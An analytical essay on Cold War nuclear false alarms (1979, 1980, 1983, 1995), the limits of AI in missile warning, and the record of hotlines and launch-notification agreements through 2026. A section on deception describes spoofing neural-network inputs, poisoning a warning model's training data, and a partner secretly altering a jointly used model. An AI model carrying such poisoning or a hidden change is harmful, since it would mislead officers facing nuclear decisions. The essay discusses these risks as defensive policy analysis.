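On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran US bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says staff were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live display. It calls newspaper reports that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake a distortion. Investigators spent four months on the problem but could not reproduce it. In a letter the Archive published, NORAD's commander left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

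Officers rejected the warning because the sensors contradicted it. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) passes on a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown explaining the incident to President Carter. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites had detected no launches. SAC and the Pentagon received sensor data directly, so officers there noticed the contradiction within a minute and ruled the alarm false in less than six minutes. By then, air defence fighters had begun to take off. The president's emergency command plane also took off, without him on board.

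Accounts differ on how far nuclear forces reacted. Kimball (2019) writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered nuclear forces to a higher state of alert, and the State Department told NATO allies the same in its *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979). Brown's version is probably more reliable because, although he had reason to sound reassuring, he was writing a secret memo to a president who could check it.

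A better classifier might have made this alarm worse. Developers have no real attack to use as training data, so they would have to train a model on simulations much like the one that reached NORAD's screens. If that display were its only input, the model would probably have classified the attack as real with high confidence. It could have detected the contradiction between the display and the raw sensor data if it had both, but officers did that without AI in a minute.

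NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm, but the request failed for lack of money. After the alarm, the government installed a separate test facility for $16 million, according to GAO, to keep tests off the live system.

Soviet data would have added little, since American sensors already showed that no missiles were coming. A call from Washington to Moscow might have been more useful. Four days after the alarm, Moscow's ambassador delivered a worried message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. The United States replied three weeks later, calling his message "inaccurate and unacceptable", according to the National Security Archive. After the alarms of 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and put their own on alert too, and a US defence official could not rule that out. An immediate call to explain why the planes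 had taken off could reduce that danger.

### 1980: the number two in the wrong place

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a faulty 46-cent circuit began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

On 28 May the false numbers appeared for six seconds, and nobody reacted. The alarm of 3 June lasted about half an hour. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), SAC's screens first showed two missiles and then 200, and within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD's screens showed no missiles because they received their data by another route. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and soon after, 220 more that had supposedly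 already landed.

Hart and Goldwater write that officers disbelieved the displays within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were shown different attacks. The duty officer at the Pentagon then convened a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under standing procedures, the conference also led Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off. The plane took off after NORAD confirmed that there was no attack.

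This may have been the night when Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, nearly woke the president. In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that an aide rang Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. A minute before he planned to ring Carter, Brzezinski learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. The Archive dates this to November 1979 and Kimball to June 1980. Kimball's date fits better with the time and the number of missiles, because the June alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. and the faulty circuit would have produced a figure made of twos and zeros. But Gates blamed an exercise tape, which points to 1979.

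Engineers quickly installed a program to catch any repeat. On 6 June NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The false missile warnings recurred, the new program failed to stop them, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the test messages so they no longer resembled warnings, and added software to compare what went into each message with what came out. It also installed a screen showing what it was sending to other command posts, which it previously could not see. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the sensor data before alerting the bombers.

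Agahi suggests using AI to recognise when a warning comes from faulty equipment. Such a tool might well have caught the stray twos, but so would a simple check on outgoing messages, which NORAD lacked. The first repair was a program engineers wrote for a fault they had seen three days earlier, and its failure is a reason not to rely on either safeguard.

Accounts differ on how close the United States came to disaster. Hart and Goldwater insisted that nuclear war had not been near, because people had correctly judged the data at every step. GAO wrote that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", which is a lesser danger. Brown told Carter that his confidence in the computers had weakened, and he wanted to make sure that repeated false alarms did not lead people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether staff would have recognised a real attack if it had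 followed a burst of stray data.

### 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the warning centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today, he reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual, although it could not yet have detected real missiles.

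Sunlight and high-altitude clouds had misled the satellites, according to History Revealed's *The Soviet soldier who saved the world*. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains how Soviet engineers had tried to prevent such errors. The satellites viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle, near the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Filters probably let through only a narrow band of infrared light, in which missile exhaust is bright and reflected sunlight is weak. The drawback was that the satellites could not see a missile until it had climbed 10 to 40 kilometres, depending on the band. The Soviet Union also placed a second group of satellites in a different kind of orbit, because sunlight was unlikely to fool both groups at once.

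Better classification would probably have helped more in 1983 than in the other three cases, because sunlit clouds are common and engineers can record thousands of examples to train a model. But Petrov's best argument was about strategy, and the software would reflect it only if its designers had built it in. They would have good reason to leave it out, because an enemy who learned that the software discounted small attacks could start with a small one.

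Readings from the silo sensors that Mosher later proposed could also have helped, by showing that the American silos were still closed. A telephone call would have been less convincing, because an American president who had ordered an attack would also have denied it. Trust was also harder at the time because the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe, as Forden and colleagues note.

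Podvig's description of Soviet procedures makes the usual story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war doubtful. A confirmed alarm would have led to a conference call among the top political and military leaders. They could then have issued a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to send a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before going further. Soviet leaders might not have retaliated even after a single explosion, which they could have taken for an accident.

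Russia may not wait as long today. Since 2020 its published doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons once it receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking. Podvig thinks the actual procedures may have changed little, and that the wording may be meant partly to keep an attacker uncertain.

### 1995: a research rocket that looked like a Trident

On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radars detected it, and their computers probably raised an automatic alarm. Forden and colleagues worked out why the rocket resembled a Trident, the missile that American submarines carry.

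The rocket had four stages, and the first two fell away before the radars could see them. The third burned out below the radar horizon but coasted into view behind the fourth, about as far back as a Trident's discarded first stage would be. The fourth stage flew at a similar height and speed to a Trident's second stage, and the nose cone came off at a similar point. Although the rocket was heading away from Russia, it crossed the path that missiles from the main US silo fields would take to Moscow. A Trident on that course might have been meant to explode at high altitude and blind the radars before a larger attack.

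Russian satellites were watching those silo fields and saw no launches, so a blinding strike made little sense. But Russia had poor coverage of the oceans, so its leaders could not rule out a launch from American submarines. They reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. President Boris Yeltsin took part in assessing the alarm, though little else is known about what happened in Moscow.

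The radar computers had matched the rocket to the right pattern, given the blurred data they had. A more advanced program would have had the same data. The rocket also had a different configuration from those that scientists usually launched from Andøya, so a model trained on the earlier launches might have done no better than the old software.

Outside information would have helped much more. Advance notice of the launch would have explained the radar track if it had reached the radar operators, and so would a quick call from the Norwegians, who could say what they had launched and when. Russian officers could also have compared their radar track with NASA's track of the rocket.

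American data on submarine launches could in principle have filled the gap that worried Moscow most. But the Cato Institute, an American think tank, doubted that Russia would believe US warning data, and proposed that the United States help Russia improve its own satellites.

### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

Even a very good warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. An illustrative calculation shows why. Suppose that the probability of an attack on any given day is one in a million. The system detects 99% of attacks, and it raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives the probability that an alarm means an attack:

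P(attack | alarm) = (0.000001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, there would be one attack and about a thousand false alarms. The table shows how the answer changes with the system's design.

| Warning system | False alarms in a million days | Chance that an alarm means attack |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| One source with a tenth as many false alarms | 100 | 1% |
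| Two fully independent sources that must agree | 1 | 50% |
| Two sources that must agree, where the second repeats a tenth of the first's false alarms | About 100 | 1% |

A tenfold cut in false alarms would be a great improvement for officers, but 99 of every 100 remaining alarms would still be false. Requiring a second, independent source of the same quality to confirm each alarm would reduce false alarms far more. If the two sources' misses are also independent, the pair would catch about 98% of attacks instead of 99%, which is a small loss. But nearly all the benefit disappears if the second source repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms.

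The real American system raised alarms more often than this imaginary one. Hart and Goldwater's list includes three threat assessment conferences in 18 months that did not follow a missile launch, or about one every six months. The count depends on what qualifies as an alarm: there was a conference about a possible threat every few days, but no warning was serious enough to bring the president into a missile attack conference. Each stage filters out most of what reaches it, so a claim that AI cuts false alarms is informative only if it specifies the stage.

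The calculation also depends heavily on the chance of an attack before the alarm. If a crisis raises it to one in a thousand per day, an alarm from a single source means an attack about half the time. Leaders who merely believe the danger has risen that far will interpret the alarm the same way. A false alarm from an excellent system could therefore convince a president who badly misjudges an adversary's intentions. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan criticised the official confidence after 1980 on related grounds. He argued that the American alarms might have gone much worse during a serious confrontation, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time.

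Bayes' theorem also helps in deciding whether to believe a rival. Suppose a satellite reports a launch, but sensors at the rival's silos show closed doors. If an attacker could always fake that reading, it would be worthless as evidence because it would look the same in war and peace. If an attacker could fake it only one time in ten, closed doors would cut the odds of an attack roughly tenfold. The Cato Institute's objection is therefore too sweeping, since a rival's data can be useful without being fully trustworthy, as long as it is hard to fake.

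### How much AI could add

Higgins (2025) argues in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* that AI could analyse more data sooner and so reduce the risk of close calls like those of the Cold War. The record partly supports this. Better classification might have prevented the Mount Hebo alarm and the Soviet alarm of 1983. In March 1980, faster calculation might have shown sooner that the Soviet missiles would land in Kamchatka, though the conference lasted only five minutes.

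Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, also expected that well-designed automation could prevent accidents and give leaders more time. They pointed out that rule-based programs had improved reliability in airliners and nuclear power plants, where conditions are predictable. Much of early warning is also predictable, because satellites pick up the same kinds of clouds, fires and reflections year after year, and software can learn to ignore them.

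AI could save only a few minutes in a false alarm like the one in 1979, when people needed about a minute to notice that something was wrong and less than six to rule out an attack. Software could shorten that time but not the wait for radar, and it cannot analyse data that nobody has collected. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged that the Russian system could detect a massive attack but was unreliable for smaller ones. In 2000, according to Forden and colleagues, Russia's satellites could watch the US missile fields for at most 17 hours a day, so more satellites would have helped Russia more than better software.

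States with weak sensors may nevertheless be the most eager to automate. Horowitz and colleagues argued that a country becomes more willing to accept risky automation as it grows more afraid of losing its ability to retaliate. That fear also makes false alarms more dangerous. Podvig argued in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006) that cutting each side's high-alert missile force to about 500 warheads would not make an accidental launch less likely, because Russian forces would remain about as vulnerable to a first strike.

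### Unfamiliar attacks and deliberate deception

The lack of data from real nuclear attacks, which also worries Higgins, affects testing as well as training. Nobody could measure the 99% detection rate in the example, because there have been no attacks to detect. Engineers can test a model on simulated attacks, but a real attacker may do something the simulation's designers never imagined.

False alarms are easier to count, but measuring how often they occur still takes years. To be 95% confident that a system raises a false alarm on fewer than one day in 1,000, its operators would have to run it for about 3,000 days, or eight years, without a single one. Showing that a new model is ten times better would take about 82 years. A major software update could mean starting the test again. Developers can speed up testing by replaying old recordings, but these contain only the kinds of clouds,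 debris and rockets that sensors have already detected, and a new kind of object can cause a false alarm, as the rocket did in 1995.

An enemy may also try to fool the system. Horowitz and colleagues describe "spoofing", in which someone alters an input so that a neural network misidentifies it with high confidence. Training on such inputs gives some protection, but no complete defence existed when they wrote. They also describe "data poisoning", in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. Early warning is unusually exposed to this because a model that recognises Russian missiles has to learn from Russian launches. Russia could vary its tests so that an American model learns the wrong patterns.

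An attacker would usually want to make its missiles look harmless rather than cause a false alarm, which could provoke a nuclear strike on its own territory. A terrorist group or a third state might prefer to cause a false alarm. Neither deception would be easy. Researchers can fool an image classifier by changing a few pixels, but an attacker would have to change how a burning rocket engine looks from orbit, then fool the radars too. Breaking into the computers that carry the data might be easier. In 1979, false data that entered the system downstream of the sensors looked convincingly like an attack, with no change to what the satellites detected.

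The opacity of neural networks makes such errors harder to find. After the alarms of June 1980, engineers could follow a message through NORAD's equipment and see where the twos appeared. Engineers have no comparable way to trace a neural network's output to a single faulty part. Older systems were not always transparent either, since NORAD never reproduced the failure of 1979. But officers that year could still compare the display with the raw data. With AI, officers may be less inclined to make that check, because people tend to trust machines too much.

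Agahi uses a strike in the 2026 war against Iran to illustrate the danger of acting on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. US forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets in that war, and on 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people. Targeting in a conventional war is a different task from missile warning, but warning officers would have even less time for such checks.

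### Why one shared model could mislead everyone

Each of the four alarms ended because somebody had information from outside the faulty part of the system. American officers had direct lines to the sensors, Petrov had his own judgement of how a war would begin, and Russian leaders in 1995 had satellites that could check the radars. A common-cause error is dangerous because it corrupts both the warning and the information used to check it.

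A single AI model could introduce such an error even if every sensor worked perfectly. If the same model interprets both satellite and radar data, a gap in its training, a bad software update or a successful deception could affect both readings at once. Officers would take the agreement between the two sensors as strong evidence, when one program had made the same mistake twice. Using the figures in the earlier table, they would think the alarm had a 50% chance of being real when the true chance was nearer 1%.

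A shared model could also remove useful disagreement between displays. In June 1980 officers became suspicious partly because different command posts showed different numbers of missiles. If one program had sent the same false picture to all of them, the officers would not have had that clue. Brown's temporary fix moved in this direction by having the backup computer give every command post the same information. But he also had the posts keep voice lines open so that staff could quickly identify false displays, and the sensor data still reached them separately.

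If rival governments used the same model under a treaty, a single mistake could mislead both at once. Each would still know whether it had launched its own missiles, so the United States could tell Russia that a supposed launch from Montana had not happened. But neither would know this about a third country's missiles. If the model mistook a research rocket for a missile from a third country's submarine, both governments might go on alert, and each might then take the other's preparations as confirmation. Joint use would also give each side a copy of the model, which it could search in private for inputs that fool it. A side that helped build the model could also hide a change in it.

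Like the Future of Life Institute, Higgins recommends using several algorithms trained on different data. This would reduce the risk of shared blind spots, but it would be very hard to prove that the models were independent. If one model repeated a tenth of another's false alarms, the two would raise a false alarm together only about once in 10,000 days, so operators might wait decades to see it happen.

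Engineers would therefore have to make the systems independent from the start. They could use separate models for satellite and radar data, written by different teams, and show officers each result alongside the raw readings. Rival states could likewise exchange sensor data and interpret it with their own software and staff. A mistake in one country's model would then not affect the other's analysis, and the other's officers would have a chance of catching it.

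## Hotlines and launch notifications in use

Rival nuclear states have exchanged warnings and explanations since 1963, without AI and mostly without sharing sensor data. They use hotlines, which carry messages between governments in a crisis, and launch notifications, which give advance notice of missile tests and space launches. Notifications have a better record than hotlines. Russia and the United States have apparently kept sending them during the war in Ukraine, even after their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear forces expired. Chinese officials have repeatedly left American hotline calls unanswered.

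### The Moscow-Washington link

The United States suggested a direct link between heads of government before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and pressed harder for one afterwards. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, notes that the United States stressed in a December 1962 working paper how easily a state can misread a rival's behaviour. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum to set up the link in June 1963, which Kennedy (1963) called "a limited but practical step forward".

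According to the Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, each government had to keep the link working on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The agreement did not require a reply. Teletype machines sent written messages over a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Later agreements added satellite circuits and fax machines, which could send maps and charts, according to the *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984). The designers chose text over speech to give leaders time to read a message carefully before answering.

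The United States used the link during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to prevent the Soviet Union from misunderstanding American fleet movements in the Mediterranean. The link was used again during the 1973 war. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) counts dozens of uses during the Cold War and quotes Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who in 1983 called the link "invaluable in major crises".

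Nobody can know whether Soviet leaders would have misread the fleet's movements in 1967 without the message. Leaders who use a hotline usually already want to avoid war, so the crises in which they use one might have ended peacefully anyway. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev settled the Cuban crisis without one. With any arrangement of this kind, historians can often find out whether a message arrived and whether anyone answered it, but rarely whether it prevented a war.

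### A duty to report unidentified objects

The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) requires the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if they see signs of interference with those systems or their communications. This duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war between them. The two sides are to use mainly the hotline for urgent messages.

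The wording would probably not have covered the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, because the sensors had detected no objects and a faulty chip is not interference. Another article lets each state decide whether to inform or question the other about other unexplained nuclear incidents. The hotline and the agreement both existed in November 1979, yet Brezhnev sent his message about the American alarm through his ambassador.

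The Soviet alarm of 1983 fits the wording better, because the satellites reported missiles that nobody could confirm. But to comply, Soviet officers would have had to ask the suspected attacker about the attack, reveal something about what their satellites could see, and get a decision from their leaders within minutes.

An agreement on AI could extend the duty to notify to false warnings that arise in software. It would not need a new institution, since the 1971 agreement already provides for consultations on amendments. Deciding when the duty begins would be harder, because a government may not want to tell a rival about a software fault before engineers have repaired it.

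The agreement also includes a binding fail-safe commitment that each side will maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, "as it deems necessary". That phrase lets each government set its own standard, and the agreement does not provide for inspections. A treaty on AI safeguards could easily end up with the same wording, which would make it easier to sign but hard to enforce.

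### From crisis centres to routine notices

According to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a congressional working group proposed "crisis control centres" in Washington and Moscow in 1983. The centres would have handled routine notices and served as a channel in a crisis. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which mainly do the routine work. Experts and translators there exchange the notices that arms control agreements require.

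Many of those notices concern missile launches. The 1971 agreement required notice only of launches that would go beyond a state's own territory toward the other state. It apparently did not cover the Soviet training launch of March 1980, because the missiles came down on Soviet territory, in Kamchatka.

The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (1988) closed this gap. It covers every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, whatever its direction. At least 24 hours ahead, the launching state must give the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land. For a submarine launch, the state need only name a sea or a quarter of an ocean as the launch area, so the notice does not give away the submarine's position. The notice stays valid for four days, and the state need not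 report a cancellation or a delay within that period.

An officer who sees a missile rise from the announced area can check whether it is heading for the announced target zone. If it is, the launch is probably the test. If it turns towards a city, the officer cannot take reassurance from the notice. A state could hide an attack behind a notice, but a single missile would make a poor first strike. The notices cannot help with false alarms when nobody has launched anything, as in June 1980 and 1983.

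President Reagan proposed launch notifications in 1982, and negotiators drafted them as part of a large treaty on nuclear reductions. In May 1988 the United States suggested a separate agreement, which it and the Soviet Union signed that month. They did not sign the larger treaty until 1991. Governments could likewise agree on one narrow use of AI, such as checking for faulty sensors, without waiting for a general treaty on AI and nuclear weapons.

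Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption of the 1988 agreement since it took effect. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic forces, in February 2023, but said it still sent launch notices. In November 2024 it notified the United States before it fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The notice presumably helped American officers recognise that the missile was not aimed at NATO.

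The evidence for 2026 is less direct. The State Department said in April 2025 that the agreement would remain in force independently of New START, which expired in February 2026. Alberque and colleagues infer that both sides still comply because neither has accused the other of stopping. The inference is reasonable because each side's satellites would detect an unannounced launch and either government could gain by complaining, but governments sometimes keep quiet about violations for diplomatic reasons.

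### The Hague Code of Conduct

The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 was an attempt to make launch notices a worldwide practice. It is voluntary, and about 150 states subscribe to it. They promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance, giving the general type of vehicle, the launch period, the launch area and the planned direction. They also describe their missile and space programmes once a year.

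China, North Korea, Pakistan, Iran and Israel do not belong to the code. Chinese officials have objected that established missile powers wrote it and that it neglects developing countries with space programmes. They would prefer talks at the United Nations.

Even the main members have not always complied. The United States at first withheld its notices while it waited for the Joint Data Exchange Center, a warning centre it had agreed to share with Russia. Russia began sending notices in 2004 and suspended them in 2008, partly because the United States was not sending any. The United States began sending notices in 2010 to encourage Russia to resume. Members keep the notices confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how well either country complies now.

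Russia had proposed a more ambitious rival plan in 1999. It included security guarantees for members and an international centre that would detect launches and share the data with all of them. Alberque and colleagues think the plan probably failed because of its complexity and the dispute over missile defence. They conclude more generally that narrow agreements built around a real security concern last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail. This fits the cases, but narrow agreements also last because they are so easy to keep, and an agreement can last for decades without preventing anything.

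### China and Russia

Most Chinese tests of intercontinental missiles fly north or north-east, towards Russia, so Russia wanted advance notice. The two countries signed an agreement in October 2009. It covers space launches, and launches of ballistic missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres that fly in specified directions, roughly towards the other country.

Each state must announce a launch between 24 hours and 30 days ahead and confirm it within 48 hours afterwards. The notices must also identify missiles launched within an hour of each other, which could otherwise look like the start of an attack. But each side may skip advance notice for one launch during the first five years and two a year after that. All notices are confidential. In 2020 the two governments extended the agreement until December 2030.

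The secrecy prevents outsiders from judging compliance, but it may also explain why China accepted the agreement. Alberque and colleagues suggest that China has avoided a similar deal with the United States partly because American intelligence could use the notices to learn when to watch. China might more easily accept a US-Chinese agreement with confidential notices and a few exceptions, though the other side could misread any launch exempt from notice.

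Limiting launch notifications to certain directions is becoming harder to justify, because in 2021 China tested a weapon that travels part of the way around the Earth and could reach Russia even if launched away from it.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to announce tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles at least 72 hours before a five-day launch period. They send the notices through their foreign ministries and diplomatic missions. The agreement also bars test missiles from flying within 40 kilometres of the border or landing within 75 kilometres of it.

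Senior officials in both countries told one of the study's authors between 2022 and 2025 that the other side had failed to announce some launches. The agreement also leaves out cruise missiles and missiles fired from submerged submarines. It allows several launches in one period, so a country could hide an attack among its tests.

One of those gaps mattered on 9 March 2022, when India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile. It flew more than 100 kilometres through Pakistani airspace before crashing. The two armies had been connected by a hotline since about 1971, but India did not use any of its hotlines to tell Pakistan what had happened. It acknowledged the accident 48 hours later at a press conference. Some Pakistani leaders still believe the launch was deliberate, and India's silence gave them a reason for suspicion, although an immediate call could not have proved that it was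 an accident.

India and Pakistan have kept up a simpler exchange more reliably. Under a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, they have swapped lists of those sites every year since 1992, even during crises. Such exchanges do little to resolve the disputes that lead to war. In May 2025, India carried out air strikes deep inside Pakistan during a conflict that lasted several days, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

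### Calls that China did not answer

The United States and China have had a presidential phone link since 1998 and a defence telephone link since 2008. Under the rules of the defence link, a side that wants to talk gives 48 hours' notice except in an emergency. Freeman and McFarland list what happened when American officials tried to reach Chinese counterparts in a crisis, through these links and by other means:

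| Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 1999: US aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | President Jiang Zemin refuses President Clinton's call for several days |
| April 2001: a US intelligence plane and a Chinese fighter collide | China's foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer a call from the US ambassador |
| Autumn 2020: China fears a US attack before the American election | General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reaches his counterpart on the defence link and reassures him |
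| August 2022: Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House, visits Taiwan | The US defense secretary and General Milley cannot reach their counterparts |
| February 2023: a US fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refuses the defense secretary's call on the defence link |

The defence link did not yet exist at the time of the 2001 failure. In 2023 the link worked, but the minister chose not to use it. His ministry said the United States had not created the "proper atmosphere" for talks.

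Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for this behaviour. Chinese leaders see hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders" that encourage the United States to take risks near China. Chinese strategists write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick call could waste. Officials below the top leadership have little authority to speak to foreigners and could face accusations of foreign influence, so calls may go unanswered until the leadership has agreed on a position, which can take days.

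The successful call of 2020 suggests that China might answer in the most dangerous crises. China accepted it when Chinese leaders thought that American military action might be imminent, and none of the refusals came at such a moment. But this is a single case, and people in unofficial US-Chinese dialogues had already told the Pentagon what worried Beijing. A warning of missile attack would leave no time for such preparation, and an answer after 12 hours would come far too late.

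China has also been irregular about announcing launches. It notified the United States before its Pacific missile test in September 2024, and again before a submarine fired a missile into the Pacific on 6 July 2026. An American official complained that the second notice came only a few hours ahead and lacked detail, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US criticizes China over limited notice before missile launch*. Global Times' *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026) reports that China's defence ministry said the notice showed openness. The notice would have broken the 24-hour rule between the United States and Russia, but China has never accepted such a rule with the United States. The two governments could dispute whether the notice was adequate because they had never agreed on what it should contain.

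### What still operates in 2026

Most of these arrangements still exist, although for some the only evidence is that nobody has ended them. It is unclear whether Russian and American leaders still use their original link. Their militaries opened a separate line in 2022 to avoid clashes over Ukraine, and US European Command restored contact between senior commanders in February 2026, the month New START expired.

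| Arrangement | Main duty | Channel | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline (1963) | Deliver messages to the head of government | Written messages by cable, radio and later satellite | Unclear |
| US-Soviet accidents agreement (1971) | Report unidentified objects, interference and nuclear accidents | Mainly the hotline | No end date |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (1987) | Exchange notices under other agreements | Centres in Washington and Moscow | Apparently operating |
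| US-Soviet launch agreement (1988) | Announce long-range missile launches 24 hours ahead | Risk Reduction Centers | In force, notices apparently continue |
| Hague Code of Conduct (2002) | Announce missile and space launches | Confidential notices among members | Operating, uneven compliance |
| India-Pakistan agreement (2005) | Announce ballistic missile tests 72 hours ahead | Foreign ministries and diplomatic missions | Renews automatically, uneven compliance |
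| US-China defence link (2008) | Handle requests for calls | Telephone, later also video | Available, unreliable in crises |
| China-Russia agreement (2009) | Announce certain missile launches and space launches | Confidential notices | Extended to December 2030 |

### What the Cold War can teach the United States and China about AI

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that people should judge it as a confidence-building measure, not as arms control. The channel and the accompanying talks would not slow either country's work on AI or change the balance of power, and they include no verification or enforcement. They could still make each side's actions clearer to the other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Lonergan thinks the Cold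 War offers some guidance, but that today's politics and technology differ enough to create new difficulties and opportunities.

This is a sensible standard, and the Cold War record supports part of it. The 1988 agreement removed no missiles, but both sides kept using it. However, Lonergan defines confidence-building measures as voluntary and non-binding, whereas the US-Soviet agreements of 1971 and 1988 were binding and set out duties, deadlines and the content of each message. The voluntary Hague Code resembles the planned AI channel more closely, and its members have followed it less consistently.

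Missile launches are also much easier to define than AI incidents. Everyone knows what counts as launching an intercontinental missile, and a rival's satellites will probably detect an unannounced launch, so each side can partly verify the other's compliance with the launch agreement. A malfunction in a classified AI system may leave no trace outside the building, so a government could hide it with little risk. Even an honest government might not know whether a strange output counted as an incident. A useful agreement on AI incidents would need to list specific events, such as an AI system entering another state's warning network without authorisation.

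*Confidence Building Measures*, an earlier article about cyber operations, says rivals have turned to such measures when they distrust each other too much for arms control but both accept that a conflict could start by accident. The United States and China clearly meet the first condition. Lonergan finds some evidence for the second in a 2021 Chinese position paper, which recognised that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation. But Alberque and colleagues think China remains convinced that it can control escalation up to the nuclear level. If so, it has less reason to answer a hotline call quickly.

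Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draw a more practical lesson from a 1998 US-Chinese maritime agreement and recommend regular meetings on a narrow subject that both sides find useful. The agreement led to frequent contacts, but it requires the two militaries only to meet, and disputes over other matters have often interrupted the talks. Meetings between officials may be most useful for building habits and contacts in calm periods, as the unofficial dialogues did before the 2020 call.

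Perry World House answers doubts that agreements can keep up with AI by arguing that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would apply to systems that will still be developing for years. This argument is more convincing for rules about messages than for rules about particular models, since governments have replaced the hotline's teletype machines without having to rewrite its purpose.

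### What AI could add to these links

Translation is the most obvious use for AI here. The Risk Reduction Centers employ translators, and software could give leaders a draft translation of an unexpected message within seconds. The sender could attach the original text so that a human translator could check any phrase that sounded like a threat. The software would help little with launch notices, because dates and coordinates need almost no translation.

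AI could also help a government draft messages, for example by flagging sentences that the other side might read as an ultimatum. Faster drafting would have drawbacks as well as benefits. The first hotline used text partly to slow people down, and a government that receives a polished message within seconds may wonder whether anyone in authority read it before it was sent.

Authentication needs cryptography more than AI. With a shared secret key, the recipient can check that a message came from a particular device and that nobody altered it on the way, which is why CATALINK relies on keys. Software that detects faked voices or video can only estimate how likely a fake is, and it will sometimes be wrong. It might still be useful for calls on ordinary telephones.

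Automatic notices look more promising for launches than for alarms. A simple program could remind officials to announce a test 24 hours ahead, or send the notice once they approved it. The receiving country's software could match each notice with satellite and radar detections and show the result to the officers on duty. With such matching, Russian radar operators could have identified the Norwegian rocket in 1995. Ordinary software could do most of this work, though AI might help with incomplete or badly written notices.

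Automatic reports of unidentified objects would be riskier. If American officers had sent Moscow a message after each of their dozen or so routine conferences a day in early 1980, Soviet officers would soon have stopped reading them. The Soviet Union could also have used the messages to learn which objects were hard to identify with American sensors. A rule requiring messages only for the much rarer threat assessment conferences would have produced few of them, but senior officers already took part in those conferences and could have decided for themselves whether to contact Moscow.

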